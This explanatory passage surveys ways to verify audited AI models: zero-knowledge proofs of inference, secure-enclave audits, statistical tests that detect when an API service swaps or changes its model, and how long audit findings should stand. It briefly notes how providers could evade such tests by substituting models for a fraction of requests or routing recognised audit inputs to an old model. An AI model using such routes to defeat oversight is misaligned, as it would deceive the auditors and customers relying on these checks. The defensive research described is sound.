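For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to verify. But Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately rather than timing a complete audit, which would probably take longer.

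Other systems prove that a particular answer came from a particular language model. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first to do this for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a later system needed 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for one with 8 billion. At that speed, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours.

The largest model covered by a proof so far has 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that its predecessor, FlashProve, generates a proof in about 72 times the computing time the model normally needs to read the prompt. The proof applies to a compressed version of the model, and the system doesn't handle hidden instructions or hidden reasoning, both common in commercial services. A 2024 system took about an hour to produce a proof for a model with 81 million parameters.

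Some faster methods check only part of the calculation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took more than six minutes to prove one calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. But each of the protocol's proofs includes some of the model's weights and internal values, which a developer with a proprietary model may not accept.

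Companies don't yet appear to sell this technology with their models. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs. It concluded that the method still needs research before companies can use it with the most advanced models. A bank could realistically request such proofs for its credit model, but probably not for its assistant.

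### Audits inside secure hardware

Instead of proving a calculation mathematically, the developer and the auditor can run it on a chip that neither of them can tamper with. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a secure enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An audit would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and test data.
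2. The enclave starts up from published software and issues a signed statement of what it is running. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware company.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result. It also publishes a signed record that links the result to codes identifying the model and the tests.
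5. When customers later use the model, it runs in an enclave that first checks the model's code against that record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

The developer never sees the tests, and the auditor never sees the weights. Limiting the output to one overall result also protects the developer, because a test program with unrestricted output could print the model's weights.

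Schnabl and colleagues tried this with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. It scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave was also about 100 times slower. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches its results for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

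These overheads matter much less for a credit model, which runs quickly on an ordinary processor. The enclave could run the postcode and income tests on such a model, or calculate its SHAP values.

The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the company behind the hardware, which was Amazon in this experiment. Running the audit on several companies' chips would make the result more credible, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence but requires much more computation for most tasks.

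| System | What it can show | Largest model tested | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | The company computed a LIME explanation as agreed | Several hundred weights, or six decision trees | 1.5 to 2 minutes per explanation |
| PANDA | No permitted change alters one decision | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes per decision |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's result on texts the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
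| FlashProve | An answer came from the committed model | 400 billion parameters | 72 times normal prompt processing |
| Attestable Audits | The result of an agreed test program | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 100 times slower than a graphics chip |

### Testing whether an online service has changed

All of these systems require the developer's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can still collect answers from an online service and test whether they appear to come from the same model as before.

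Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers to the same prompts. One pile comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service today. The test measures how similar the answers are within each pile and between the piles:

distance = similarity within the first + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

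If answers within each pile match in 60% of positions on average, and answers from different piles also match in 60%, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If the match between piles falls to 40%, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the piles many times and checks how often the shuffled piles are at least that far apart.

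The test typically caught 77% of changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text, using about ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published models.

A service can evade this test by switching models for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance once a different model answered 20% of requests. It could also raise false alarms because honest companies run the same model on different software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models. It warns that passing doesn't certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

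*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for services that occasionally substitute another model for the one they claim to run. The test calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in how companies run the model, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings, while the older tests in the comparison never detected it. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test had at most a 7% chance of detecting it.

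An auditor who ran the test every month on the honest service with the 6.9% false-alarm rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The test also usually flagged an honest service that added its own instructions to every prompt. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove cheating by itself.

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't use it on a proprietary model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs only the service's answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a language model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, though, two words are practically tied as the most likely, and the model may start with either one. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so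 that the model starts with only one of them.

The auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers. About three-quarters of the 131 services tested had at least one such prompt. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of the kept prompts and asks again later.

Suppose both words are equally likely and the auditor later collects three answers to one prompt. Even if the model hasn't changed, all three answers will be the same word 25% of the time. With ten answers, this happens only 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues combined the results from three answers to each of five prompts. Given one changed model and one unchanged model, their method rated the changed one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Checking every hour would cost roughly $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

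They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched Together AI's public notice that it was sending requests for one model to an entirely different one. The method doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. The cause could be new weights, new instructions or different hardware, so the auditor would have to ask the provider or repeat the audit's tests.

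Some important changes don't involve the weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. A commitment to the weights alone would not have revealed the faults.

The bank's credit model is easier to monitor because the same application should always get exactly the same score. The auditor could save the scores of 3,000 applications and resubmit the applications each month. If a new model scored one application in a thousand differently, the auditor would have a 95% chance of noticing. But a dishonest developer could recognise the saved applications and send them to the old model. It would be better for the auditor to keep the old model in a secure enclave and run new applications through both models.

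### How long a finding should stand

Laws usually make an audit valid for a fixed period. New York City's hiring law, for example, lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. If the bank's developer retrained its model every three months, an annual audit would cover one model and miss the next three.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits according to how quickly each part of a system changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. They would also do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that can change at any moment, such as a model's settings and behaviour.

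They also want certificates to depend on up-to-date records. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending review. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes, and auditors would avoid overreacting to minor ones. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

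For the home-loan audit, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches the published commitment | Proof or enclave record with each decision | Repeat the postcode and income tests |
| The bank's cut-off is the same | The bank's records | Recount the decisions that a small change would reverse |
| Applicants resemble those in the audit | Monthly comparison of incomes, debts and postcodes | Test a new sample of applications |
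| The credit bureau's data arrive complete | Daily count of blank fields | Review the affected refusals |

The third condition is there because, as Owotogbe and colleagues note, changes in real-world data can make earlier robustness results less representative.

Nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent of the thresholds financial auditors use to decide whether an error is material. The bank's auditor could run last year's 10,000 applications through each new model and require a full audit if more than 1% of the decisions changed. But that would allow 100 changed decisions. If all of them fell in one postcode with 200 applicants, half of those applicants would get a different decision. The auditor should also set a limit for each postcode.

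Once the auditor has written the tests, repeating them can take little work. A secure enclave could run the postcode test on every retrained model, and the bank could use only the models that pass. Someone would still have to add new test applications regularly and decide whether the tests cover the right risks.

An applicant may complain after the developer has replaced the model that refused her, and an auditor can't recover a deleted model from its commitment. The bank's contract should therefore require the developer to keep each version of the model, along with the secret random number used in its commitment, for as long as applicants can challenge that version's decisions.
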